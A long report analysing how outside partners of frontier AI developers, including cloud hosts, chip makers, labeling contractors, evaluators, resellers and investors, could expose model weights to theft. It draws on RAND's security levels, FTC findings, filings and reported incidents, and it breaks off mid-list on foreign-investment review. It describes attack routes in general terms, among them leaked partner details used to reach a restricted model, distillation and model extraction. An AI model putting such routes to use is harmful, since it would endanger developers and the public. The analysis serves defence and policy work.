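# How the outside partners of frontier AI developers expose model weights to theft

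## The outside parties that can reach model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to any input. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude has an enormous number of them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but they rely on outside partners. They rent data centers, buy chips, hire contractors to grade answers, let outside experts and governments test models, and take money from investors who want to know how the business is doing. Each of these partners gets some access to a developer's machines, models or plans, and some of that access could be used to reach the weights.

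### Why a stolen copy is gone for good

The US research institute RAND (2024) studied how developers could protect their weights and explained why weights matter more than most other AI secrets. Training a frontier model takes vast computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights contain the result of that spending, and to use them a thief needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network, which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

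A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. Its filters, usage logs and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. The copy retains the developer's safety training, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them. Digital files can also be copied perfectly, so a developer that recovers one stolen file still can't tell how many others exist. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's first Llama model, in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral.

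Some people doubt that such a loss would be grave. In 2023 William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat it was already "too late" to worry about leaks because capable models were free to download. The article also cited a Stanford policy brief that found little evidence of added risk from open models. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, agreed that the open models of the day were not the main danger. He still spent almost half his time protecting Claude's weights because he feared what criminals or states might do with stronger models. They disagreed partly because they had different models in mind. RAND, too, sees no value in guarding a copy of weights that a developer has already published, so partner access matters for the models that developers have decided to withhold.

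Partner access is a much bigger problem because developers can't keep the weights in one secure place. A model works only while its weights are loaded into the memory of the chips that run it. Claude's weights filled a terabyte-sized file in 2023, according to VentureBeat, and RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially. An AI chip typically has less working memory than that, so each copy runs on a group of chips, and each group can serve only a limited number of people at a time. A developer with millions of users therefore runs many copies at once, spread over several data centers so that answers arrive quickly and the service survives an outage. RAND considers this need for constant online availability a serious constraint on how far anyone can isolate a commercial model.

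The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy out of a building, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer. But every additional copy needs its own protection, and RAND warns that even otherwise comprehensive security fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

### One model's path from training to release

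The first outside partner involved in a typical frontier model is the chip maker. Before training begins, it designs the processors and writes much of the low-level software that runs them, and it supplies updates and repairs for years afterwards. RAND's list of routes to an organization's weights includes the equipment and services that the organization uses. From the third security level upwards, RAND's advice covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

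The chips are often in a cloud company's data centers. Training produces the weights there, and the developer copies them back to such data centers when it starts serving users. The cloud company controls physical access, power and the network, and often also the software that divides machines among customers.

Labeling contractors converse with the model and rate or correct its answers so that the developer can train it further. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers.

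Outside evaluators then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. These tests can require a version with some safeguards switched off, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models running without cyber safeguards in a third party's evaluation environment. It also describes the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, running Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards and with internet access given deliberately. One evaluator may work for several developers at once, so a weakness at one small partner can affect much of the industry. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that incidents at all three companies involved a single testing firm.

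After release, resellers offer the model to their own customers, often inside another product. Many pass each question to the developer's servers and return the answer. Others run the model on machines they control, and a few arrangements go as far as what RAND calls on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently. These arrangements differ greatly in how much they expose the weights to theft, even if the customer sees the same chat window.

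Investors do not need access to a developer's machines, but they may still learn about its finances, future models and computing plans. Some investors also run large cloud businesses, including Google and Amazon, which had both invested in Anthropic by 2023. RAND includes vetting investors among the measures for resisting state-backed attackers.

### Five kinds of access

Two resellers or two cloud companies may have quite different arrangements, so a partner's type of business is a poor guide to what it can reach. The five categories below therefore group partners by what they can technically reach, whatever their contracts permit. The categories are original to this report, not an industry standard.

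- Holding access means that the partner has its own copy of the weights. OpenAI stated in October 2023, in a post that VentureBeat quoted, that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models to no outside company except Microsoft.
- Host access means that the partner owns or runs the machines on which the weights are stored or used. A cloud company that rents servers to a developer for training has it, even if none of its employees has permission to open the file.
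- Supplier access means that the partner makes, updates or repairs the hardware or low-level software of those machines. Nvidia, which sells AI processors together with the software that drives them, is an example.
- Query access means that the partner can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but does not have the weights. Anthropic's labeling contractors had this.
- Information access means that the partner learns about designs, methods, systems or plans but cannot reach the model. An investor who receives confidential reports on a developer's next data center has it.

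The most important difference is whether a partner holds a copy of the weights or only hosts the developer's copy. If a partner holds a copy, a thief can steal it without attacking the developer. If the partner only hosts, the thief must also get past any protection the developer has placed on the rented machines. This may include confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and is meant to shield it even from the machine's owner. Suppliers have less direct access to any particular file, but one compromised update can reach many data centers at once.

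Some kinds of query access reveal much more about a model's internals than others. Someone who scores a fixed set of answers learns little. A customer with full API access can learn far more, because they may be able to see the probabilities behind each word or retrain a version of the model.

The table shows which kinds of access each partner tends to have. "Usual" means the access comes with the job, "sometimes" means it depends on the deal, and a dash means the role does not normally include it. The entries are judgments about typical roles and do not describe any one company's contract.

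| Partner | Holding | Host | Supplier | Query | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | – | – | Usual | Sometimes | Usual |
| Cloud host | Sometimes | Usual | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usual |
| Labeling contractor | – | – | – | Usual | Sometimes |
| Outside evaluator | – | – | – | Usual | Sometimes |
| Government tester | – | – | – | Usual | Sometimes |
| Reseller | Sometimes | Sometimes | – | Usual | Sometimes |
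| Investor | – | – | – | – | Usual |

A company with two roles has the access listed in both rows of the table. A cloud host that designs its own chips, resells the model and owns shares in the developer could have every kind of access listed. This is one reason cloud companies deserve more attention than the far larger number of people who only type questions.

### Theft, unauthorized use and disclosure

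Press reports tend to use "breach" or "theft" for three losses with different consequences. Theft of weights gives an outsider a permanent working copy of the model. In unauthorized use, someone runs the model without permission, but the weights stay where they were, and the developer can end the use by closing the account or fixing the flaw. Disclosure reveals secrets about the model or the systems around it. It can't be undone, but the secrets alone do not let the recipients run the model.

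After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors working through labeling platforms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web reports that they used models without authorization, outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, a fast response would have stopped further copying but would not have affected the copy already made.

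Leaked information can make unauthorized use of a model possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a small group found the restricted model by guessing its online location. The group based its guess on Anthropic's file systems and the names of its earlier models, details exposed in a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The group reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* may well describe the same incident, since both accounts involve contractors and Mythos Preview. It reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond a vendor's system.

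Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. US agencies have accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND counts distillation among its routes to weight theft because its study covers "mimicry" as well as copying. This report classes it as unauthorized use instead, because the imitator ends up with different weights and an imperfect likeness, and has to pay for training. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that buying conversations from third parties is harder to catch. A reseller that stores customer chats would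 be an obvious source of those conversations.

Unauthorized use and disclosure can both bring an attacker closer to stealing the weights, though neither is itself theft of them. Anyone who can query a model can send inputs to the machines that run it. The routes to theft that RAND lists include sending inputs that make a server run the attacker's code and trying to reconstruct the weights from the model's outputs, which is called model extraction. The experts RAND consulted agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible these AI-specific attacks were. A model that is good at finding software flaws could also help an intruder look for them in the developer's own systems.

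An attacker who learns from a leak where copies of the weights are stored, which vendor services the machines and which employees can approve access has fewer places to search and fewer people to bribe or deceive. Details of the model's architecture are also useful, because a thief needs them to run the weights, and RAND notes that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. In the Mythos case, information leaked from a partner led to unauthorized use of the model but, according to Anthropic, nothing further. It is therefore unclear how hard it would have been to go on to reach the weights.

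### Security levels

RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, and SL2 is enough against opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts by professionals. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. SL4 should hold against most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should hold against most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable.

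SL2 already calls for a review of vendors' security, and SL3 calls for a supply chain as secure as the developer itself. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

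### What the evidence can establish

Outsiders rarely get to inspect these arrangements, so they have to judge partners on partial evidence. Contracts and securities filings set out what a partner may do and must protect, but they don't show whether its staff follow the terms. Threat models collect expert judgments about which routes to the weights are feasible, including routes that no attacker has yet been caught using. Case reports from AI companies can prove that a route has worked at least once, but they are a bad basis for estimating how often, because many security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

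Other industries' longer record of cloud intrusions and supplier breaches gives a better idea of how hosts and vendors fail, but most of those intruders wanted emails or customer data, not a terabyte of model weights. Laboratory attacks show what an attacker can do to a chip or server under conditions the researchers chose. Developers' own claims may be the only inside description of a system, but developers have a commercial interest in sounding secure. Trials of safeguards can show whether a restriction on a partner holds up under attack, and how much speed or convenience the developer gives up for it.

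## What contracts and filings say about cloud and compute partners

Contracts and securities filings are the most formal record of what developers have agreed to share, but partners' actual access can be narrower or wider. A cloud company may never ask for the copy of the weights that its contract permits, and a technician with no right to see the weights may still repair the machines that hold them. The full contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders know them mainly through press releases, summaries in filings, and one government investigation that had the power to demand internal documents.

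### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sent compulsory orders for information to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The orders concerned three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in a developer that also rented computers from it. Public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

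Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, and in certain cases the cloud company could also test or commercialize them. The FTC staff counted AI models, training methods and source code as core technologies. Section 5.3 of the study, on sensitive technical and business information, lists generative AI models, development methods and confidential work on chip design among the things that partners shared, and it refers to explicit model-sharing agreements. The staff did not specify whether sharing a model meant handing over the weights (holding access) or only letting the partner's researchers send it questions (query access), so the study doesn't establish how many cloud companies have their own copies.

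Much of the knowledge passed between companies through their employees. At least one partnership provided for employee exchanges, in which staff could join the partner's teams and spend most of their working time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Another document recorded an interest in having senior engineers help the partner with model training, fine-tuning and faster inference (running a trained model to produce answers). An engineer who does that work will probably learn the model's architecture, and may need permission to load its weights.

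Some purely commercial terms also affect security. At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. If the partner's machines run the model, the weights must be on them by release day, and probably earlier for testing. The developer then can't keep its newest model only on its own systems for a few months while it watches for attacks.

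All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so they can use what they learn from their partners. One had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which resembles distillation except that the outputs came through a partnership. Another wrote that partnering would help it learn the "art" of refining such models more quickly than waiting for its own to mature. One company in the study described a risk that cloud partners would end up "cloning" a developer's research. In a blog post about the study, the FTC staff left open how cloud companies share information between their cloud, investment and AI development teams. This matters for the security of weights as well as for competition, because a support engineer who knows where a customer keeps its model is a greater risk if the cloud company's own model developers can ask for that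 information.

Two of the FTC's commissioners objected to part of the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish it but dissented from all of section 5, which includes 5.3. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the future of the industry, and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined him, although she valued the study for describing the partnerships in more detail than anyone had before.

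The two commissioners criticized predictions about competition. Neither disputed that the sharing took place, and they did not object to section 4, whose facts section 5.3 largely restates. The staff had to anonymize what they published, which is a bigger problem for the question of weight theft. "At least one partnership" could refer to any of the three, and the evidence is now more than two years old. Staff studying competition also had no particular reason to count the copies of a weights file or find out who could open it.

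### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's work is the best-documented case of a cloud company with rights to a developer's weights. In November 2023, in remarks that FTC staff quoted, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared overnight, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", not just to serve the existing product. He said it also had the people, the computing power and the data.

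However, a license to a model's intellectual property gives a company permission to use the model but doesn't establish whether the company has a copy of the weights. The licensee might run the model only on machines where the owner controls the weights, receive the weights on the first day, or receive them only if the owner goes out of business. Nadella's remark implies one of the more generous arrangements, since a company can't keep developing a model without access to its weights. OpenAI's October 2023 statement that only Microsoft received its unreleased weights is stronger evidence, because it describes delivery.

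Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025 and published a summary of the new terms. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which the summary called "research IP", would last only until 2030, or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, if that came first. (OpenAI defines this roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The summary excluded model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models from research IP, and Microsoft kept its rights to them. Models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use counted as research IP, so Microsoft had rights, for the shorter period, even to some models that OpenAI might never release.

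The license covers weights by name, which, together with the 2023 statement, makes it likely that Microsoft has held its own copies of at least some of OpenAI's strongest models. The published terms did not include a delivery schedule, the number of copies, or any limit on which Microsoft employees could open the weights. These details would matter more to a thief than the expiry date. A copy that only a handful of people can reach adds little to the risk OpenAI already carries, but Microsoft may be the easier target if hundreds of researchers can load it.

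### Anthropic's contracts for SpaceX's data centers

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computers from SpaceX, a direct competitor. SpaceX had entered the AI business earlier that year by acquiring xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains the Grok models. It owns two large data centers, Colossus and Colossus II. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) described a plan for Anthropic to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus, in Memphis, which would let it raise its usage limits. Higher limits require running more copies of Claude, so the weights are very likely on SpaceX's machines, although Anthropic could have moved other work there to free up space elsewhere.

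SpaceX disclosed the main terms because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus of June 1, 2026, Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia processors across both sites, high-speed networking and exabyte-scale storage. An exabyte is a million terabytes, so disk space puts no practical limit on how many copies of a model could accumulate there. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, for a total of roughly $45 billion if the contracts run their full term. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic keeps ownership and intellectual property rights in its content, models and data.

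The three-month minimum is absent from the May 20 wording of SpaceX's original filing, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). That version let either party leave on 90 days' notice. Either SpaceX corrected its summary or the parties changed the contracts, and outsiders can't tell which. Investors who read a filing may see only the company's description of a contract, not the contract itself.

In the same passage, SpaceX stated that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of the two sites that Anthropic uses. It did not explain there how it separates its customers' work from its own, or state whether Anthropic has its own buildings and network, who administers the storage, or whether SpaceX's staff can log in to the machines. The ownership clause would help Anthropic in court if SpaceX misused its models, but it does not physically prevent anyone from copying them.

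SpaceX presented the arrangement as flexible partly because it could move the capacity to its own projects if needed. Machines that run Claude could therefore be training Grok a few months later. AI processors lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, but disks keep their data, so Anthropic would have to erase them, or destroy the keys to any encrypted files, before it left. Ninety days is enough time for that if the two companies cooperate, but the deadline would be harder to meet if the two competitors were in a dispute.

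The case for trusting SpaceX is mainly commercial. Anthropic's rent is worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX, which told investors that it expected to sign more such contracts. Google followed in June 2026, agreeing to rent about 110,000 Nvidia processors for $920 million a month from October, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of the company's filings by Cape Fear Advisors. A host that stole one customer's model could expect to lose the others. This is a good reason to doubt that SpaceX's management would order a theft, but it does much less to deter a disloyal employee or an outside hacker.

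Renting computers can also be part of a much closer relationship. SpaceX's April 2026 agreement with Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, combined computing capacity with joint work on AI models, including Grok. SpaceX expected Cursor's data on how programmers use the tool to improve its own training. It reported no such exchange in describing its contracts with Anthropic, another compute customer, which apparently only rented machines.

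### Who hosts the main developers' models

SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's hosts. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and several of its partners have described their side of the arrangements in filings or announcements. The companies that supply it with computing capacity include:

- Amazon, which offers its own Trainium chips. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put one recent agreement at up to five gigawatts of new capacity. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that a deal with Amazon would add inference capacity in Europe and Asia, where some customers must keep their data within a particular country. Copies of the weights would then sit under more legal systems.
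- Google, which offers its own chips, called TPUs. Futurum Group counted another five gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom.
- Microsoft, through its Azure cloud. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, listed Azure among Anthropic's sources of capacity.
- CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026), the multiyear deal covers both building and deploying Claude in US data centers.
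- Akamai, better known for delivering web content. Verdict reported a cloud agreement worth $1.8 billion.
- TeraWulf, which has leased Anthropic roughly 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for twenty years, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the lease in TeraWulf's own filing.

A contract for computing capacity does not show that the weights of Anthropic's best model are at a given site. Anthropic might use Akamai's machines for ordinary web traffic, or reserve one cloud for training and another for older models. Only the CoreWeave announcement clearly mentions both building and deploying Claude. A list of partners drawn from filings alone would also have been incomplete, because Cape Fear Advisors found the CoreWeave deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

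The legal owner of a machine may be yet another party. Cape Fear Advisors also described a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A vehicle like this has host access on paper, since it owns machines that may run the model, but it may not employ anyone who can enter the building. The operator that replaces failed disks poses a more realistic risk of theft. A landlord such as TeraWulf may fall between the two, depending on whether it provides only the building and power or also runs the computers.

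Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023, but OpenAI has since added other providers. It signed contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, and in an October 2025 renegotiation Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Within a week, OpenAI and Amazon announced a $38 billion deal. Meta builds its own data centers but agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave. Google serves Gemini largely from its own data centers. Its rental of chips from SpaceX does not necessarily mean that Gemini's weights will go there, because Google may want the chips for its cloud customers.

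These lists overlap a good deal. CoreWeave has contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a flaw in how it runs its data centers could put the models of three competing developers at risk. Amazon hosts both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer has reduced its dependence on any single supplier, which protects it against outages and price rises. But this probably weakens security, because an attacker needs only one poorly protected host and now has more hosts to try.

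Anthropic's need for computing makes this hard to undo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. Many of the sellers may also be shareholders. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners", and the FTC staff had earlier cited reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. The lack of a vote limits their formal control over Anthropic but has no bearing on what they can reach as hosts. (Their rights to information as investors are a separate matter.)

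Prospectuses also list risk factors, which are things that might go wrong for the business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks" from its own technology, alongside more usual warnings. In a more ordinary example that bears directly on hosting, SpaceX warns in its filing that unauthorized access to its computer systems, or to those of third parties it uses, could interrupt its services and damage trust in the company. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to cover everything. SpaceX's warning confirms that it regards a breach as a material risk, but outsiders can't tell from it whether Claude would be easier to steal from Colossus than from Amazon.

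### What chip designers learn from joint engineering

A company can learn a lot about a model without running a data center. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied included plans to develop chips together. Anthropic described working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future generations of Trainium. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped refine Microsoft's Maia chip and tested it with OpenAI's models. The cloud companies wanted this feedback because it improved their chips, and one participant estimated that it had produced better performance for the price.

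The independent chip designers have similar arrangements. Microsoft described the supercomputer it built for OpenAI in 2020 as a joint effort with OpenAI and Nvidia. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to develop its own AI processors with Broadcom, and separately agreed with AMD to share technical expertise on future products. The next month, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that they would adapt Claude to run well on Nvidia's chips and adapt future Nvidia designs to Anthropic's needs. Anthropic also uses AMD processors, according to Park.

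The companies don't publish what their engineers tell one another, but designing a chip for a particular model requires them to share some details. The chip's designers need to know how much memory the model takes up, how the developer divides it among chips, how much data passes between those chips, and what numerical precision it uses. These details reveal the model's approximate size and much of the architecture that a thief would need to know to run stolen weights.

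Chip makers can gain access to part of a model's weights when they help developers debug crashes. The software that drives AI chips often works only with one maker's chips, as Nvidia's CUDA and Amazon's Neuron do, so a developer may need the maker's help to find out why a model crashed. A crash report that includes the contents of the chip's memory could contain some of the weights. Any single report poses little risk because a frontier model is spread over many chips, but a maker that routinely collected such reports would have another collection of sensitive data to protect.

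Chip designers can do most of their work without the real model. A file of random numbers with the same layout as the weights takes up the same memory and runs at about the same speed, so a developer can provide a realistic test without handing over anything worth stealing. Engineers do need trained weights to test whether answers get worse when a chip stores each number with fewer digits, but those of an older or smaller model may be good enough.

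## What investors are entitled to learn

Most investors can't access a developer's models or machines, and have only contractual rights to information about the business. These rights matter for weight theft because a developer's budgets and plans can show where it rents computers, how many, and from whom. Several large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI also supply these companies with computers, so they learn much more than an ordinary shareholder would.

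### Reports and inspections

Investors in private companies negotiate their rights deal by deal, but many US deals start from the same template, the *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade group. *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the information that investors receive as mainly financial figures and data on who owns the shares.

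Under the template, a "major investor" is one that holds more than an agreed number of shares. It receives annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year and quarterly accounts within 45 days, and some deals add monthly accounts. It also receives the board-approved budget and business plan for the coming year, broken down by month. An AI developer spends so much on computing that a detailed budget could show when it expects a new data center to open. Some investors also get a catch-all right to request further information about the company's business and prospects, according to Built In's *Founder Cheatsheet*, although the company can refuse to disclose trade secrets.

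Inspection rights allow a major investor to visit the company's properties, examine its books and question its officers during business hours. But the company can withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential, and model weights are among the clearest trade secrets an AI developer has. A developer that rents its data centers may also be unable to let investors tour them.

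The template has optional wording that denies these rights to competitors, but its definition of a competitor leaves out many investment funds. A fund doesn't count if it owns less than 20% of any rival company and has no right to appoint a rival's directors. Such a fund could own 15% of one frontier developer while receiving the accounts and budget of another. In its drafting notes, the NVCA explains that most large venture funds expect this exception, and advises caution with strategic investors that may actually be competitors.

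### Board seats and observers

A director helps oversee a company's strategy and approve its budget, and generally has a right to see more than a shareholder does. Directors might hear about an unreleased model, a planned data center or a recent break-in long before anyone else outside the company. But they have no reason to receive the weights, since board papers are things like forecasts, minutes and slides, and a director can vote on a model's release without a copy of it.

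Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's registration statement. Investors therefore can't fill most of the seats on the board.

A board observer attends meetings but cannot vote. The template entitles observers to the same papers as directors, but the company can withhold papers or ask an observer to leave if the discussion would reveal trade secrets or cause competitive harm. These exceptions only work if someone notices beforehand that an item is sensitive. A finance team, for example, might not think of a slide comparing the security of two data centers as a trade secret.

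Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. FTC staff noted that a spokesperson expected Microsoft to keep receiving information after giving up the seat, partly through regular meetings with stakeholders. They also noted that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one of the three cloud partnerships they studied, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions.

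### How an investor's files could help a thief

Investors' rights to information do not normally give them access to model weights, but what they learn could help someone plan to steal the weights. This risk arises when a developer sends an investor a budget, expansion plan or board paper that mentions sites, suppliers or senior staff.

The template then allows the investor to share this information with its lawyers, accountants and consultants, with its affiliates and partners in the ordinary course of business, and with possible buyers of its shares who agree to keep it confidential. Optional wording extends this to prospective partners, such as people a fund is asking to invest. A major investor can also ask the company to upload its reports to a portfolio management platform, software that funds use to track their holdings. A single budget could easily end up on the systems of a dozen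 organizations, and few of them would think of themselves as guarding an AI model.

An attacker can break into the weakest of those systems or deceive someone who uses it. An attacker who learns the name of a site can find out which local contractors have keys to the building, and knowing a supplier's name helps narrow down which equipment to study for flaws. The attacker still has to get into the developer's or host's systems, find the weights file and copy it out.

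Contracts offer modest protection against this. *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights*, a note by the law firm Stradley, warns that parties sometimes forget to include a confidentiality clause. The template has one, but a ban on disclosure to competitors is only suggested in a drafting note. A confidentiality clause gives the developer grounds to sue a careless investor, but that does little to help if a foreign intelligence service has already read the files.

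Financing deals can spread information about sites. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the share-trading company Augment, describes how Apollo and Blackstone sought other lenders for the financing vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. Reports of the deal placed the data centers in New York, Texas and Louisiana, among other states. Prospective lenders may well see more precise details, because they want to know what they are lending against.

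An attacker may not need an investor to find a data center. These are enormous buildings that require permits and power lines, and local newspapers write about them. Knowing which building holds the newest model and who can approve access to it would be much more useful, but investors have little reason to ask. The information a purely financial investor receives probably saves an attacker some time but rarely determines whether the theft succeeds.

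The last part of this route has a precedent in the Mythos Preview case, where the leaked details came from a contractor. A leak from an investor would be harder to trace. Someone who forwards a budget from a fund's email account leaves no record on the developer's systems, and if forty people had the same document, the developer may never learn which of them leaked it. A lack of publicly known leaks would therefore be weak evidence that investors keep technical secrets well.

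### Investors that also supply the computers

By Cape Fear Advisors' count, seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock alongside the November 2026 public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the stakes Anthropic expected its two main cloud partners to hold afterwards. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft had committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic had committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

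A shareholder that also hosts the developer's computing can combine what it learns in each role. The reports it receives as a shareholder might show that the developer plans to double its computing next year, without identifying the buildings. As a host, it knows which of its own buildings the developer uses but may not know what the developer has planned elsewhere. With both kinds of information, the company can work out how much of the developer's business it hosts and where the next large cluster will go, and so can anyone who breaks into its email.

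The FTC staff found evidence of this overlap. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner's own service had, and one received weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the partner to share financial and performance data. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs, and the staff noted that such information could help cloud companies decide where to build data centers and what to put in them. This part of the published study is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell how precise the information was.

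Financing terms give companies further reasons to share information with investors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that Anthropic filed before its listing. Broadcom had agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash for rent on chips. Google and Amazon had agreed to provide money as Anthropic reached milestones, on terms that depended on the number of chips delivered and Anthropic's revenue. Investors need the relevant figures to check whether a company has reached a milestone, so these deals probably involve regular reports even if the shareholders' agreement doesn't require them.

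A cloud company that invests in an AI developer might keep its investment team away from the engineers who run the developer's machines, but there is reason to ask for evidence of that separation before relying on it. One cloud company stated publicly that separate teams had handled its investment and the developer's commitment to buy cloud services. However, FTC staff read internal documents suggesting that multiple companies saw the two as linked. That finding concerns how the companies made deals, and doesn't prove that shareholder reports reached data-center staff.

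The template's exclusion of competitors seems to fit cloud companies that fund a developer while training rival models, but the same definition has a blank where the parties can name a company that never counts as a competitor. An exclusion would also affect only the investor's rights as a shareholder. A cloud company could still learn a great deal through its hosting contract, and any right to the weights would come from a license, as Microsoft's does, rather than from its shares.

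### Foreign and sovereign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of US agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It once concentrated on takeovers, but the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) extended its reach to certain investments that do not give the investor control, including some small stakes.

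These rules apply to US businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A minority stake in such a business comes under review if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

- access to "material nonpublic technical information"
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
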